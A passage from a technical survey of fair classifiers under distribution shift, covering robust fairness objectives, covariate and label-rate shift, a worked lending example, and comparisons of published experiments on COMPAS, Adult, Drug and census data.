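This is an increasing, concave function of T alone, so every classifier that minimises the robust objective also minimises the ordinary one with the fairness weight multiplied by 1 + ε/√T. With two groups, T lies between 1 and 2, so ε = 0.3 has the same effect as raising the weight by 21% to 30%. Any advantage over the ordinary method must therefore come from how researchers choose the weight or run the optimisation, not from a different set of attainable classifiers.

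Their main guarantee has a similar limitation. For any shift and any positive limit, some combination of ε and fairness weight keeps the target's demographic parity gap below that limit. But the lender can't use the theorem to find that combination without target data, or to predict how accurate the classifier will be.

The best argument for the method is that it can train on small random batches, as large models do. Fairness measures are unreliable on such batches. If a perfectly fair rule approves half of each group at random, a batch with five people from each group will show an average gap of about 25 percentage points by chance. Training on that gap would keep correcting unfairness that doesn't exist. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn rewrite the penalty as a sum with one term per person, maximized over an auxiliary matrix. A random batch then gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which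 to adjust the model, and they prove that training converges for any batch size. The algorithm for Definition 1 needs the whole target at each step.

*f-FERM* (2023) extends the approach to f-divergences, a large family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. It again combines norm balls with unbiased batches. It leaves open which divergence best balances performance and fairness.

### Known group proportions

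In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) assume that only the proportions of demographic groups, P(A), change between the source and target populations. The distribution of features and labels within each group, P(X, Y | A), stays fixed. The user supplies the new proportions, either exactly or as intervals. The algorithms, called Shifty, return a model only if it passes a high-confidence test of fairness under those proportions, and otherwise return no model.

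These proportions differ from the target group marginals in Γ, which also depend on the missing labels. In the invented example, each group has 100 members in both regions, so P(A) doesn't change, but the marginal for group 0 falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the signed gap grows from 0 to 0.30. A guarantee based on group proportions would not apply here, because the people within group 0 have changed.

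This kind of shift does no harm if the fairness measure compares the same groups whose proportions change, because a group's true positive rate doesn't depend on its size. It can do harm when the proportions of some other attribute change. Suppose the lender compares women and men, and its true positive rate is 70% for men of all ages, 90% for younger women and 50% for older women. If younger and older people each make up half of the source, and repayers of each gender are equally common at both ages, the rate for women is also 70%. If older people make up 80% of the target, the rate for women falls to 58%. A lender that knows only that older people will make up between 50% and 80% of the target has to plan for a gap of up to 12 points.

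Census offices publish such proportions, so the required knowledge is often available before any applications arrive. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, re-ran the original experiments with the published code. They summarise the original claim as high-confidence fairness without a loss in performance, given enough training data. The option to return no model matters when data are scarce. Definition 1 always produces a classifier, even when the source provides almost no information about the target.

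### When label rates change within groups

Covariate shift keeps the chance of repayment the same for people with the same file. One can also turn this around and assume that repayers have the same mix of files in both regions, as do defaulters, while the number of repayers changes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this assumption separately for each group:

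P_trg(X | Y, A) = P_src(X | Y, A), while P(Y = 1 | A) may change

Their example is a hospital that predicts a disease. The disease becomes more common in one demographic group, but its symptoms stay the same.

Equalized odds then carries over exactly from one region to the other. If repayers in group 0 have the same mix of files in both regions, a fixed rule approves the same share of them in each, and the same is true for defaulters. Since this holds in every group, the gaps between groups also stay the same. Chen and colleagues had already noted this in 2022 under the same assumption.

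Demographic parity doesn't carry over. If π is the share of a group that repays, its approval rate is

π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take two groups in which 30% repay, and a rule with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both. The lender approves 38% of each. If the repayment rate in group 0 rises to 50%, the lender approves 50% of that group and still 38% of the other. The approval rate moves by the change in π times the difference between TPR and FPR, so a more accurate rule drifts further. (For the same setting, Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on the gap that adds up these movements for all groups, whatever their direction.)

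Asiaee and Aryan also prove that an informative rule can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if the movements in the two groups are equal. Parity doesn't generally survive when both repayment rates grow by the same factor, although they say in one remark that it does. For example, if rates of 20% and 40% both double, they rise by 20 and 40 points. Under a rule that separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, the second group's approval rate then rises twice as much as the first's.

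The assumption also lets the lender estimate its error rates in the target without any target labels. TPR and FPR come from the source, the lender counts approvals in the target, and rearranging the formula gives

π_trg = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The expected share of wrong decisions in each group is then π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR. The estimate of π becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because the calculation divides any error in the approval rate by their difference. An error of 0.05 in the approval rate becomes an error of about 0.08 in π if the difference is 0.6, and 0.5 if it is 0.1.

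For lenders that need demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan adjust each person's score to the new repayment rate and then choose a cut-off for each group that equalises approval rates. In a test on synthetic data, this reduced the gap in approval rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%. Choosing the cut-offs without adjusting the scores reduced the gap almost as much, to 0.023. Both versions raised the equalized odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15, so the lender gives up equalized odds, which would have held under the shift without any correction.

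### The same applications, two different answers

Suppose now that group 0 has 35 salaried and 65 self-employed applicants in the target, and that group 1 is the same as in the source. The lender has no target labels.

Under covariate shift, the repayment rates in group 0 stay at 80% for salaried people and 20% for self-employed people. That gives 28 salaried and 13 self-employed repayers, or 41 in total.

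Under group-conditional prior shift, the lender reasons from the files of repayers. In the source, 40 of the 50 repayers in group 0 were salaried, as were 10 of the 50 others. So 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters are salaried, and π has to satisfy

0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.35

The solution is π = 0.25, or 25 repayers, of whom 20 are salaried and five self-employed.

| Group 0 in the target | Covariate shift | Group-conditional prior shift |
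|---|---|---|
| Salaried people who repay | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Self-employed people who would repay | 13 of 65 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| True positive rate | 28/41 = 68% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Signed gap (group 1 is at 80%) | 0.12 | 0 |

The applications are consistent with both columns, and collecting more of them would not help distinguish between the two. The demographic parity gap is 25 points in both because it doesn't depend on labels.

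Acting on the wrong assumption can create the unfairness that the lender wants to prevent. To close the gap in the first column, the lender could approve a random 37% of the self-employed people in group 0, which would raise the group's true positive rate to 80%. If the second column is correct, the same policy raises the rate to 87%, leaving group 1 seven points behind. The game in Definition 1 does not protect against this mistake. With a source constraint tight enough to fix the repayment rates in group 0, its uncertainty set contains the labels in the first column and excludes those in the second.

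Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior shift. Since at least 20% of both repayers and defaulters in group 0 are salaried, no value of π can produce a target with fewer than 20 salaried people in a hundred. At exactly 20, as in the original example, π would have to be zero. Covariate shift is compatible with any mix of applicants, provided that every kind of applicant also appears in the source. A small number of outcomes would usually decide between the two. If the lender gives loans to the 35 salaried applicants, about 28 should repay under covariate shift and about 20 under prior shift.

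### What a broader set costs

For this target, the lender's existing rule has a signed gap of 0 under group-conditional prior shift and 0.12 under covariate shift. If any reweighting of the source records is possible, the gap can be as large as 1. A lender that requires a gap below 0.05 would keep its rule under group-conditional prior shift and approve some self-employed people under covariate shift. If it allowed for any reweighting, it would have to treat all applicants almost identically, unless it could predict every training record correctly. Only this broadest set is certain to cover both columns of the table above, but using it means giving up most of the information in the lender's data.

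A narrow assumption is therefore very useful when the lender has a reason to believe it and can check it against early repayments. When the lender can do neither, a bound like that of Chen and colleagues or a Wasserstein audit still shows how large a shift the current rule could withstand, although both depend on a limit that the lender has to choose.

| Approach | What may change | What the lender must know about the target | Fairness quantity | Kind of result |
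|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Labels, within Ξ and Γ | Features and groups, with estimated target group marginals | Signed gap under one worst-case labelling | Training objective |
| Mandal and colleagues | Weights of the labelled records, without limit | Nothing | Demographic parity or equalized odds under every weighting | Training objective with a convergence guarantee |
| Du and Wu | Selection probabilities, within ε of an estimate | Unlabelled data, or a plausible range for each cluster | Covariance that stands in for demographic parity | Training objective |
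| Chen and colleagues | Each group's distribution, within a limit B_g | The size of the shift in each group | Demographic parity, equalized opportunity or equalized odds | Guarantee for any given classifier |
| Ehyaei and colleagues | Features, within Wasserstein distance δ | A plausible δ, and unchanged shares of each group and label | Demographic parity, equalized opportunity or equalized odds | Audit with a finite-sample guarantee |
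| Baharlouei and Razaviyayn | Dependence between decision and group, within ε | Nothing, but the choice of ε is a guess | Mainly demographic parity | Training objective that works with small batches |
| Giguere and colleagues | Proportions of demographic groups | The new proportions, exactly or as intervals | A group fairness measure chosen by the user | High-confidence guarantee, or no model |
| Asiaee and Aryan | Label rates within each group | Features and groups | Equalized odds, which carries over, and demographic parity, which drifts | Exact guarantee, audit without target labels, and adjusted cut-offs |

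## Tests on artificially shifted data

Researchers can test a fair classifier without waiting for new outcomes. They take a fully labeled data set, split it unevenly into a source and a target, and hide the target's labels until training is over. Rezaei and colleagues tested their classifier this way in 2021. A team at Google Research India ran a similar test in 2023 and got a very different result.

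### The 2021 experiment

Rezaei and colleagues used four public data sets.

| Data set | What the classifier predicts | Records | Features | Groups | Records in each target sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 6,167 | 10 | Race | 2,467 |
| German credit | Good or bad credit | 1,000 | 20 | Gender (with the coding problem described earlier) | 400 |
| Drug | Type of drug consumer, from personality and demographics | 1,885 | 11 | Race | 754 |
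| Arrhythmia | Whether a patient has an irregular heartbeat | 452 | 279 | Gender | 181 |

The researchers created each shift along the first principal component. A record's position on this component is c, which has mean m and standard deviation s in the full data set. They first drew 40% of the records as the source, with each record's chance proportional to the height at c of a bell curve centred on m + α with standard deviation s/β. From the remaining records they drew the target, also 40% of the full set, using a bell curve centred on m with standard deviation s. The three strengths of shift were (α, β) = (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 3).

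At the weakest setting, the two bell curves are identical, but the samples still differ a little. The source sample is drawn first and takes many of the central records, so the target sample is more spread out. On Arrhythmia, for instance, Memarrast reports standard deviations of 3.25 for the source and 3.80 for the target.

The two stronger settings are much harder on some data sets than on others. If one treats c as Gaussian, Memarrast's figures give a mean squared importance weight between 3 and 4 on COMPAS. On Drug and Arrhythmia it is infinite at both stronger settings, because the target's variance is more than twice the source's.

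The comparison included six other methods.

| Method | Corrects for the shift | Corrects for unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | No |
| RBA | Yes | No |
| Logistic regression with importance weights | Yes | No |
| Post-processing by Hardt, Price and Srebro | No | Yes |
| Fair logistic regression (the 2020 classifier) | No | Yes |
| Fair logistic regression with importance weights | Yes | Yes |

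Rezaei and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times in each setting and averaged the prediction error and the DEO on the target. They report searching for μ between −1.5 and 1.5, a wider range than the grid from −1 to 1 mentioned earlier.

### Results on the four data sets

The robust fair classifier had the lowest average DEO in 10 of the 12 settings. In four of those 10, it also matched or beat the best baseline on prediction error. If all seven methods were equally good, a given method would come first that often less than once in five million tries. This assumes the settings are independent, but each data set supplied three of them.

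On COMPAS the classifier had the lowest DEO at every strength of shift, but the fairness penalty contributed little to this result. At the larger shifts the selected μ was close to zero, which makes the classifier nearly the same as RBA. RBA and fair logistic regression did almost as well. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that this shift happened to favour fairness.

The German credit results are better evidence for the penalty. The robust fair classifier had the lowest DEO at every shift strength, with competitive error, while every other method except RBA became less fair as the shift grew.

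On Drug, the classifier had a high DEO at the weakest shift and outperformed the others only as the shift intensified. At the weaker shifts, its results, like RBA's, depended heavily on how accurately the researchers had estimated the density ratios. On Arrhythmia, it had the lowest DEO but made slightly more prediction errors than the baselines.

Memarrast, who prepared the data sets and ran the baselines, describes the same experiment a little differently in the 2023 thesis. There the classifier has the lowest DEO in 11 of 12 settings, but its loss on COMPAS is higher than that of RBA and fair logistic regression. In the 2021 paper, it has the lowest error on COMPAS. The fairness result is therefore more stable than the error result.

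### Sampling noise in the measured gap

Even a perfectly fair rule will show some DEO on a small sample. Suppose each group has n positive records in the target and the rule finds each of them with probability t. The signed gap then varies around zero with standard deviation

√(2t(1 − t)/n)

and its average absolute value is about 0.8 times that. If the two groups are the same size, half of each is positive, and t is 70%, a perfectly fair rule would show these gaps:

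| Data set | Positives per group in the target | Average DEO of a perfectly fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 617 | 2.1 points |
| Drug | 188 | 3.8 points |
| German credit | 100 | 5.2 points |
| Arrhythmia | 45 | 7.7 points |

Averaging over ten samplings makes this floor more precise but doesn't lower it, because DEO drops the sign of each gap before the averaging. The horizontal axes of the published charts end between 10 and 25 points, so on the smaller data sets much of the measured DEO may be noise. (The calculation assumes a cut-off on the scores. Gaps between average scores would be less noisy.)

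The floor also differs between methods. On Arrhythmia, a rule that finds 95% of positives would have an average DEO of 3.7 points, while an equally fair rule that finds 70% would have one of 7.7. A method can therefore reach a lower DEO by giving nearly everyone a positive label. Reporting the average signed gap alongside DEO would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

### A re-test with fifty target records

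The Google team's comparison, published in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, appears to be the only independent re-test of the 2021 classifier. The team calls that classifier Robust Shift Fair (RSF) and used it as a baseline for its own new method.

The researchers kept Drug and Arrhythmia and replaced the other two data sets. Their version of Adult has 2,213 people and 97 features. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. Communities and Crime has 2,185 communities and 122 features. The task is to predict which communities have a high rate of violent crime, and the groups are communities with and without a white majority.

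They again shifted the data along the first principal component, but with another rule. A record's chance of entering the target was proportional to

exp(γ(c − b))

where b is the 60th percentile of c and γ sets the strength. (The value of b makes no difference, since it multiplies every record's weight by the same factor.) The target took 40% of the records, and the rest went to training and validation. The main experiments used γ = 10 and 50 runs per method. For training, the methods could use only 50 unlabelled target records.

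A γ of 10 produces a severe shift. A record one unit further along the component is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn next. The chance of ending up in the target rises from 5% to 95% over only about 0.4 units, whereas the standard deviation of c in the 2021 Arrhythmia samples was between 1.8 and 4.2. The target is therefore almost exactly the top 40% of records along the component, and the source is the rest.

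The team measured fairness by equalized odds and found RSF "consistently worse across the board". For Adult they also give exact error rates and the difference in accuracy between the groups:

| Method | Prediction error | Accuracy difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 17.7% | 5.8 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 18.4% | 3.2 points |
| Robust classifier of Mandal and colleagues | 22.5% | 6.1 points |
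| RSF | 33.6% | 11.9 points |
| Z-score adaptation | 63.4% | 11.1 points |
| Importance weights from KLIEP | 20.8% | 4.4 points |
| Importance weights from LSIF | 19.4% | 6.7 points |
| Weighted entropy (the new method) | 14.8% | 3.0 points |

Adversarial debiasing trains a network to keep a second network from inferring people's groups from its internal representation. Z-score adaptation restandardises the data with the target's means and standard deviations. KLIEP and LSIF fit the importance weights without first estimating the source or target density.

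The plain network does not correct for shift or enforce fairness, yet it made fewer errors than every method except the new one. Both versions of importance weighting made more errors than the plain network, though their fairness penalty may account for part of the difference. RSF had the second-largest error, after z-score adaptation, but other methods also handled this shift badly.

### The weighted-entropy method

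The new method starts from a bound on the log loss in the target:

target loss ≤ source loss + ε · E_trg[exp(−r) · H(p)]

Here r is the density ratio P_src/P_trg, H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, and ε is a number large enough that no label's true probability is more than ε times the predicted one. Everything on the right except ε can be estimated without target labels. (One step of the printed proof fails where r is above 1. The bound still holds, because the term that the step replaces is negative there.)

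Training minimises the source loss plus λ₁ times the weighted entropy on the unlabelled target records. A second network supplies the values of r and is trained to maximise this entropy. Its estimates of r must average 1 over the target, and their inverses must average 1 over the source, as they would for the true ratio. The classifier trains on source data alone for 15 passes, then with the full objective for another 35.

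The entropy has a weight of 0.90 for someone with r = 0.1 and 0.05 for someone with r = 3. Moving a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces its entropy from 0.69 to 0.33. Training therefore makes predictions more confident for people who are rare in the source, which is the opposite of what RBA does. This works well if the pattern in the source continues into the target, but otherwise the classifier becomes confidently wrong and ε grows. For example, a predicted probability of 0.01 for a label whose true probability is 0.8 requires an ε of at least 80. The Google team tested the assumption and found ratios above 5 for at most four validation records, but those records came from the source side of the split.

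A separate term, with weight λ₂, promotes fairness by penalising the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' internal representations in the target. If the representations matched perfectly, the classifier would approve the same share of each group, so the term promotes demographic parity directly and equalized odds only indirectly. The team chose λ₂ by grid search, with values from 0.0001 on Communities and Crime to 0.1 on Drug. RSF's μ instead comes from the search for a zero gap under Q.

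On Adult, most of the improvement came from the entropy term. With λ₂ at 0.01, raising λ₁ from 0 to 1 reduced the error from 23.8% to 14.8% and the equalized odds gap from 0.131 to 0.075. With λ₁ at 1, raising λ₂ from 0 to 0.01 reduced the gap from 0.091 to 0.075, a change smaller than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.03. Raising λ₂ to 1 increased the gap to 0.093 and the error to 42%.

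The method's best fairness result, an equalized odds gap of 0.002 on Drug, probably arose because the network gave almost everyone the same label. Giving everyone the same label makes the gap zero and the error equal to the share of people with the other label. The reported error was 32.9%, with a standard deviation of just 0.14 percentage points over 50 runs. By the calculation above, a perfectly fair rule that distinguishes between people would typically show a gap nearly twenty times as large on a test set of that size. The reported 32-fold improvement in fairness over LSIF on Drug probably has the same explanation.

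### Shifting only one group

The Google team also introduced asymmetric covariate shift, in which the features of one group change while those of the other stay the same. This can happen when the training data cover one group thoroughly but include only some kinds of people from the other.

Matching the groups' representations can backfire in this case. Suppose the lender's source records cover every kind of applicant in group 1 but only salaried applicants in group 0, while group 0 is mostly self-employed in the target. Training moves these self-employed applicants to a part of the representation that group 1 occupies. Nearly all the labeled applicants there are from group 1, so the classifier predicts that those from group 0 will repay at the same rate. If self-employed people repay 30% of the time in group 1 and 20% in group 0, the classifier overestimates the repayment rate for those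 in group 0 by half.

The weighted entropy is meant to counter this by accounting for where the target records lie. When the team shifted only group 0 on Arrhythmia, adding the entropy term changed the error from 28.6% to 27.6% and the gap from 0.080 to 0.071, both well within one standard deviation. On Drug, the error fell from 35.9% to 31.9% and the gap from 0.076 to 0.006. These results again look like those of a classifier that gives everyone the same label. On Communities and Crime, the plain network and adversarial debiasing did about as well as the full method.

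Asymmetric shift should also be difficult for the 2021 classifier. RBA would misestimate the target group marginal of the shifted group only, and unequal errors in the marginals distort the gap.

### Why the two studies disagree

RSF also did badly on Drug and Arrhythmia, which both studies used, so the choice of data sets does not explain the conflict. But the two versions of Drug may not be comparable. In the 2021 charts for the two weaker shifts, the error axes run from 21% to 24% and from 15% to 20%, while in the re-test the best method was wrong about 33% of the time.

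The choice of fairness measure can't explain why Rezaei and colleagues' classifier has an error of 33.6% on Adult when a plain network gets 17.7%. It could explain a larger gap in equalized odds, because they tested the classifier for equalized opportunity, which doesn't constrain false positive rates.

The number of target records matters more. The 2021 experiments used between 181 and 2,467, and the re-test used 50. When the Google team varied this number on Adult, RSF's error fell as the target sample grew. The new method still outperformed RSF at every sample size tested, so a shortage of records is part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

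The sampling rule is the other strong candidate. With γ at 10, the source contains hardly anyone like the people in the target, so the true r is close to zero for most of them. RSF is designed not to use their features in that case, so it gives everyone in a group nearly the same score. A cut-off may then give the whole group the same label, in which case the equalized odds gap is either 0 or 1. No choice of μ can restore the lost information. A plain network instead extrapolates from the source, which evidently worked on Adult.

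The published results can't distinguish this explanation from bad density estimates. The Google team varied γ on Arrhythmia but compared only its own method and z-score adaptation. Running RSF at γ = 0, where source and target have the same distribution, would have been a useful check. If RSF still made many more mistakes than a plain network, the overlap could not be the cause.

The second team was also promoting a rival to RSF, and each team's classifier won in the tests that its own team designed. The second team did run a new grid search for RSF's settings and report its best results, and it used 50 target records because of the problem it wanted to solve. Still, such a small target sample suits a method designed for few records, just as the 2021 samples suited a method that needs an estimate of each density.

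### Estimating the density ratio from two components

Rezaei and colleagues estimated r by kernel density estimation. They projected the records onto the first two principal components and centred a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each resulting point. The estimated density at any point is the average height of these curves there. They did this separately for the source and the target, then divided one density by the other.

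Dividing is risky where the target density is close to zero, so they first added a small constant κ and rescaled:

pᵢ = (dᵢ + κ) / Σⱼ(dⱼ + κ)

where dᵢ is the estimated density at record i. They set κ to 0.001 for Arrhythmia and 0.01 for the other data sets. If the two sums are equal, a person with a target density of 0.05 and a source density of zero gets a ratio of 0.01/0.06, or 0.17, when the true ratio may be zero. A person unlike anyone in either sample gets a ratio of 1, the same as someone equally common in both. The classifier then makes an ordinary, confident prediction in a region where it has no data at all.

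The estimates are also noisy in small samples. For a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and curves of width 0.3, the typical error relative to the average estimate is as follows:

| Records in the sample | At the centre | Two standard deviations out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 84% |
| 400 | 12% | 30% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 12% |

With 50 records, the estimate away from the centre is nearly useless. The rescaling may also distort the ratios, because each sum grows with the number of records. With 50 target records and about 1,100 source records, as on Adult, every ratio would be about 22 times too small. The 2021 samples were equal in size, so they avoided this. The parameters θ could compensate by growing 22-fold, but the L2 regulariser penalises that. Whether this affected the re-test depends on how closely the Google team followed the original method and which regularisers it tried.

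Using only two components discards information as well. Two applicants with the same values on both components get the same ratio, even if they differ in other ways. For example, if the share of self-employed people rises in the target but self-employment is only weakly related to the first two components, the estimated ratio for self-employed applicants stays near 1. The classifier's predictions are then no more cautious for them than for anyone else.

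Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, studied a different use of density ratios, measuring how fair a regression model is. They found that changing only the density-ratio estimator could change which of several models appeared fairer.

### What better ratio estimates could repair

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* proved in 2025 that dividing an estimated target density by an estimated source density can work for estimating an average over the target. Researchers have long believed that this is a bad way to get a ratio, since a small error in the denominator can become a large error in the result. If the importance weight rarely exceeds a limit B, it is enough to learn the target density to within ε and the source density to within ε/B, and to discard the records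 whose estimated weight is above B.

For two nearby Gaussians in d dimensions, however, the guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² records. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.1 means 400 records in two dimensions, about 12,000 for the 11 features of Drug, and over 900,000 for the 97 features of Adult. Reducing the data to two components is therefore understandable, even if it misses part of the shift. A common alternative is to train a logistic regression to tell source records from target records and convert its probabilities into ratios. The same work gives the first guarantee for this method, but the required number of records grows as 1/ε⁸.

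The weights can also be unbounded, as they are for two Gaussians with different means. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, handle this by comparing the target with a mixture of source and target. (This is a different Liu from the co-author of RBA.) If w is the importance weight and the mixture is half and half, the relative ratio is

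φ = 2w/(w + 1)

which never exceeds 2. They estimate φ, cap it just below 2, and convert it back to w. The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. A φ of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99, and a φ of 1.99 to a weight of 199.

This method needs many more unlabelled records than labelled ones. For regression with squared error, Liu and colleagues get nearly the best possible rate if the number of unlabelled records grows at least as fast as the number of labelled records raised to the power 1 + 1/(2ι), where ι ≥ ½ measures how smooth φ is. With 1,100 labelled records and constants ignored, that would be about 1.2 million unlabelled records at ι = ½ and 36,000 at ι = 1, compared with 50 in the re-test.

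Another approach makes errors in the ratio matter less. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse a method that first fits a pilot model to predict the labels. It applies this model to the target and uses reweighted source records only to correct the model's mistakes. Their bound on the excess error in the target contains the term

4 · (error of the ratio) · (error of the pilot model)

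plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. If the ratio is off by 0.5 and the pilot model by 0.1, the term is 0.2. With a perfect pilot model it would be zero, however bad the ratio was. Plain importance weighting has no such protection.

None of these results applies directly to the 2021 classifier, which puts the inverse ratio r inside the formula for each person's log-odds. But they suggest a better way to estimate the target group marginals, because a marginal is an average over the target. In an earlier example, a group makes up half the target and 20% of its members are positive, but RBA predicts 0.5 for everyone, which puts the marginal at 0.25. A doubly robust estimate would compare RBA's predictions with the recorded labels of the group's source members, reweighted to match the target. The predictions are 0.3 too high on average, so the estimate would lower the marginal by 0.5 ×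 0.3 = 0.15, to the correct 0.10. The correction would be noisy if a few source records had most of the weight. The new marginal could also contradict the source constraint, as could any figure that doesn't come from RBA.

If the source contains nobody from some part of the target, the lender can't infer how those people's labels turn out, even from perfect knowledge of both densities. At γ = 10, the re-test comes close to this situation for much of the target. More unlabelled records would have improved the estimate of r there, but a more accurate r would mostly have confirmed that RSF should be uncertain.

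### What the sampling rule builds in

In both studies, a record's chance of selection depended only on its position on the principal component. Two people with the same features and group therefore had the same chance of entering the target, even if their labels differed, so covariate shift holds by construction. Such a test can show whether a method works with noisy ratios and limited data when its main assumption is true, but not how it would behave under concept shift.

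The sampling rule also makes density estimation easier than it would be in practice. Since selection depends only on c, the true density ratio also depends only on c, however many features the data set has. Rezaei and colleagues looked for the shift on a plane that included the axis along which they had created it. A lender moving to a new region has no reason to expect its applicants to change along the first principal component of its old records.

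On Drug, estimating the densities on two components gave much better results than using the first alone, which is puzzling because the second component carries no information about the shift. The constant κ may explain this. Densities are lower on a plane than on a line, so the same constant pulls the estimated ratios more strongly towards a common value, which would reduce the noise. If so, the improvement came from smoothing, and estimating densities in still more dimensions may not give the more consistent results the researchers hope for on data of this kind.

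An experimenter who chose the sampling rule can also compute the true ratio, for instance by repeating the draw thousands of times and counting how often each record lands in the source and in the target. Neither comparison tests the classifier with these exact ratios. If the classifier did well with them on Adult at γ = 10, errors in the density estimates would explain RSF's result. If it still misclassified a third of the records, the most likely cause would be the caution that the method prescribes when source and target barely overlap.

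## Evidence from shifts that occurred naturally

Sampling that ignores labels guarantees covariate shift, but a real change of region, hospital or year does not. Rezaei and colleagues left tests on naturally biased data to future work, and none of the studies described here runs their classifier on such data. The studies do show how well real shifts meet the classifier's requirements, which are covariate shift, overlap between source and target, and a record of group membership in both.

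### Could the adversary choose the real labels?

The source constraint Ξ admits the target's real labels only if applying the target's real label rates to the people in the source reproduces the recorded averages. An experimenter who has the target's labels can check this.

In group 0 of the invented lender's source data, 40 of 50 salaried people and 10 of 50 self-employed people repay. If the real rates in the new region are 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20%, applying them to the source gives 35 salaried and 15 self-employed repayers. The total is still 50, so the real labels are in the adversary's allowed set if the features count only total repayers, but not if they also count salaried repayers, because 35 is not 40. Richer features stop the adversary from choosing implausible labels, but they also make it more likely that a change in label rates puts the real labels outside the set.

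Γ can also exclude the truth. At the new rates, 14 of the target's 20 salaried applicants and 24 of its 80 self-employed applicants repay, for a total of 38. Γ includes the truth only if RBA predicts exactly that number, which is harder when overlap is poor because RBA's cautious predictions distort the estimate.

### Income in the US census

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a set of prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task is to predict from 10 features whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its national version for 2018 has 1.66 million records.

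They trained an ensemble of decision trees on one state and tested it on the other 49. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap between racial groups could each rise or fall. A classifier adjusted to satisfy parity in the training state could violate it in another. Differences between years had much less effect than differences between states. When they trained on the whole country in 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and the parity gap stayed essentially constant, with or without a fairness correction.

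Chen and colleagues also reused 2014 income classifiers on 2018 data, but state by state and with men and women as the groups. They plot the changes in accuracy and demographic parity, without giving numbers, as an example of how accuracy can fall while unfairness grows. This need not contradict the national result, because increases in some states and decreases in others can cancel out, and the two teams compared different groups using different kinds of classifier.

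Chen and colleagues also measured which variables had shifted, using a test that gives each one a divergence score. Between states, race scored 0.255, sex and weekly hours 0.036 each, class of worker 0.027, and the label only 0.00013. Between 2014 and 2018 within a state, the label shifted most, scoring 0.1, while every feature scored below 0.01.

These scores help explain why parity was so stable over time, which Ding and colleagues found somewhat surprising. If the mix of people hardly changes, a fixed classifier approves nearly the same share of each group, regardless of how many now earn more than $50,000. Accuracy also depends on the labels, so it can still fall. The labels probably changed partly because wages rose while the threshold stayed at $50,000.

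For the game in Definition 1, moving between states therefore looks fairly promising and moving from 2014 to 2018 does not. If people with the same file are likelier to pass the threshold in 2018, their real label rates will not reproduce the 2014 averages, and Ξ excludes them. (If the change is a pure group-conditional prior shift, equalized odds carries over without any correction.)

The survey would be a good test for the 2021 classifier because it records race and sex in every state, and an experimenter can hide one state's labels during training. Sampling noise would also be lower than in the older benchmarks. With 10,000 positives per group and a true positive rate of 70%, a perfectly fair rule would show an average DEO of about half a point, compared with 5.2 points on German credit. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* offers 15 more tasks, each with its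 own shift, in areas including finance, education and health care.

### How common are changes in label rates?

Chen and colleagues' scores suggest that covariate shift is a reasonable description of differences between states, but other work on the same survey is less encouraging. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 shifts between places in three of the census tasks (51 × 50 ordered pairs per task). It describes changes in label rates as prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. Local wages are a plausible example. Two nurses of the same age, with the same education and hours, may earn $45,000 in one state and $60,000 in another, and nothing in the ten features accounts for the difference. A low average score for the label can also hide increases for some kinds of people and decreases for others.

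*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a broader study, covering 172 source-target pairs from eight tabular data sets in its 2025 revision. The most common shifts were changes in the label rates given the features, although most research on robust learning concentrates on changes in the features. For most of these pairs, therefore, we should not expect the real labels to be among those that an adversary tied closely to source averages can choose.

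The same study compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations and found that robust algorithms performed no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the uncertainty set or its size. The study measured predictive performance, so it does not show that robust training fails to improve fairness. But it raises a question about the model underlying the 2021 classifier, whose log-odds, apart from the fairness term, are a weighted sum of the listed features, as in logistic regression. On the national census tasks, Ding and colleagues got 77.1% accuracy on income from logistic regression and 79.7% from tree ensembles. For predicting who commutes for more than 20 minutes, the figures were 57.4% and 65.0%. A robust method built on the less accurate kind of model starts at a disadvantage unless it is given better features.

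### Skin conditions in two countries

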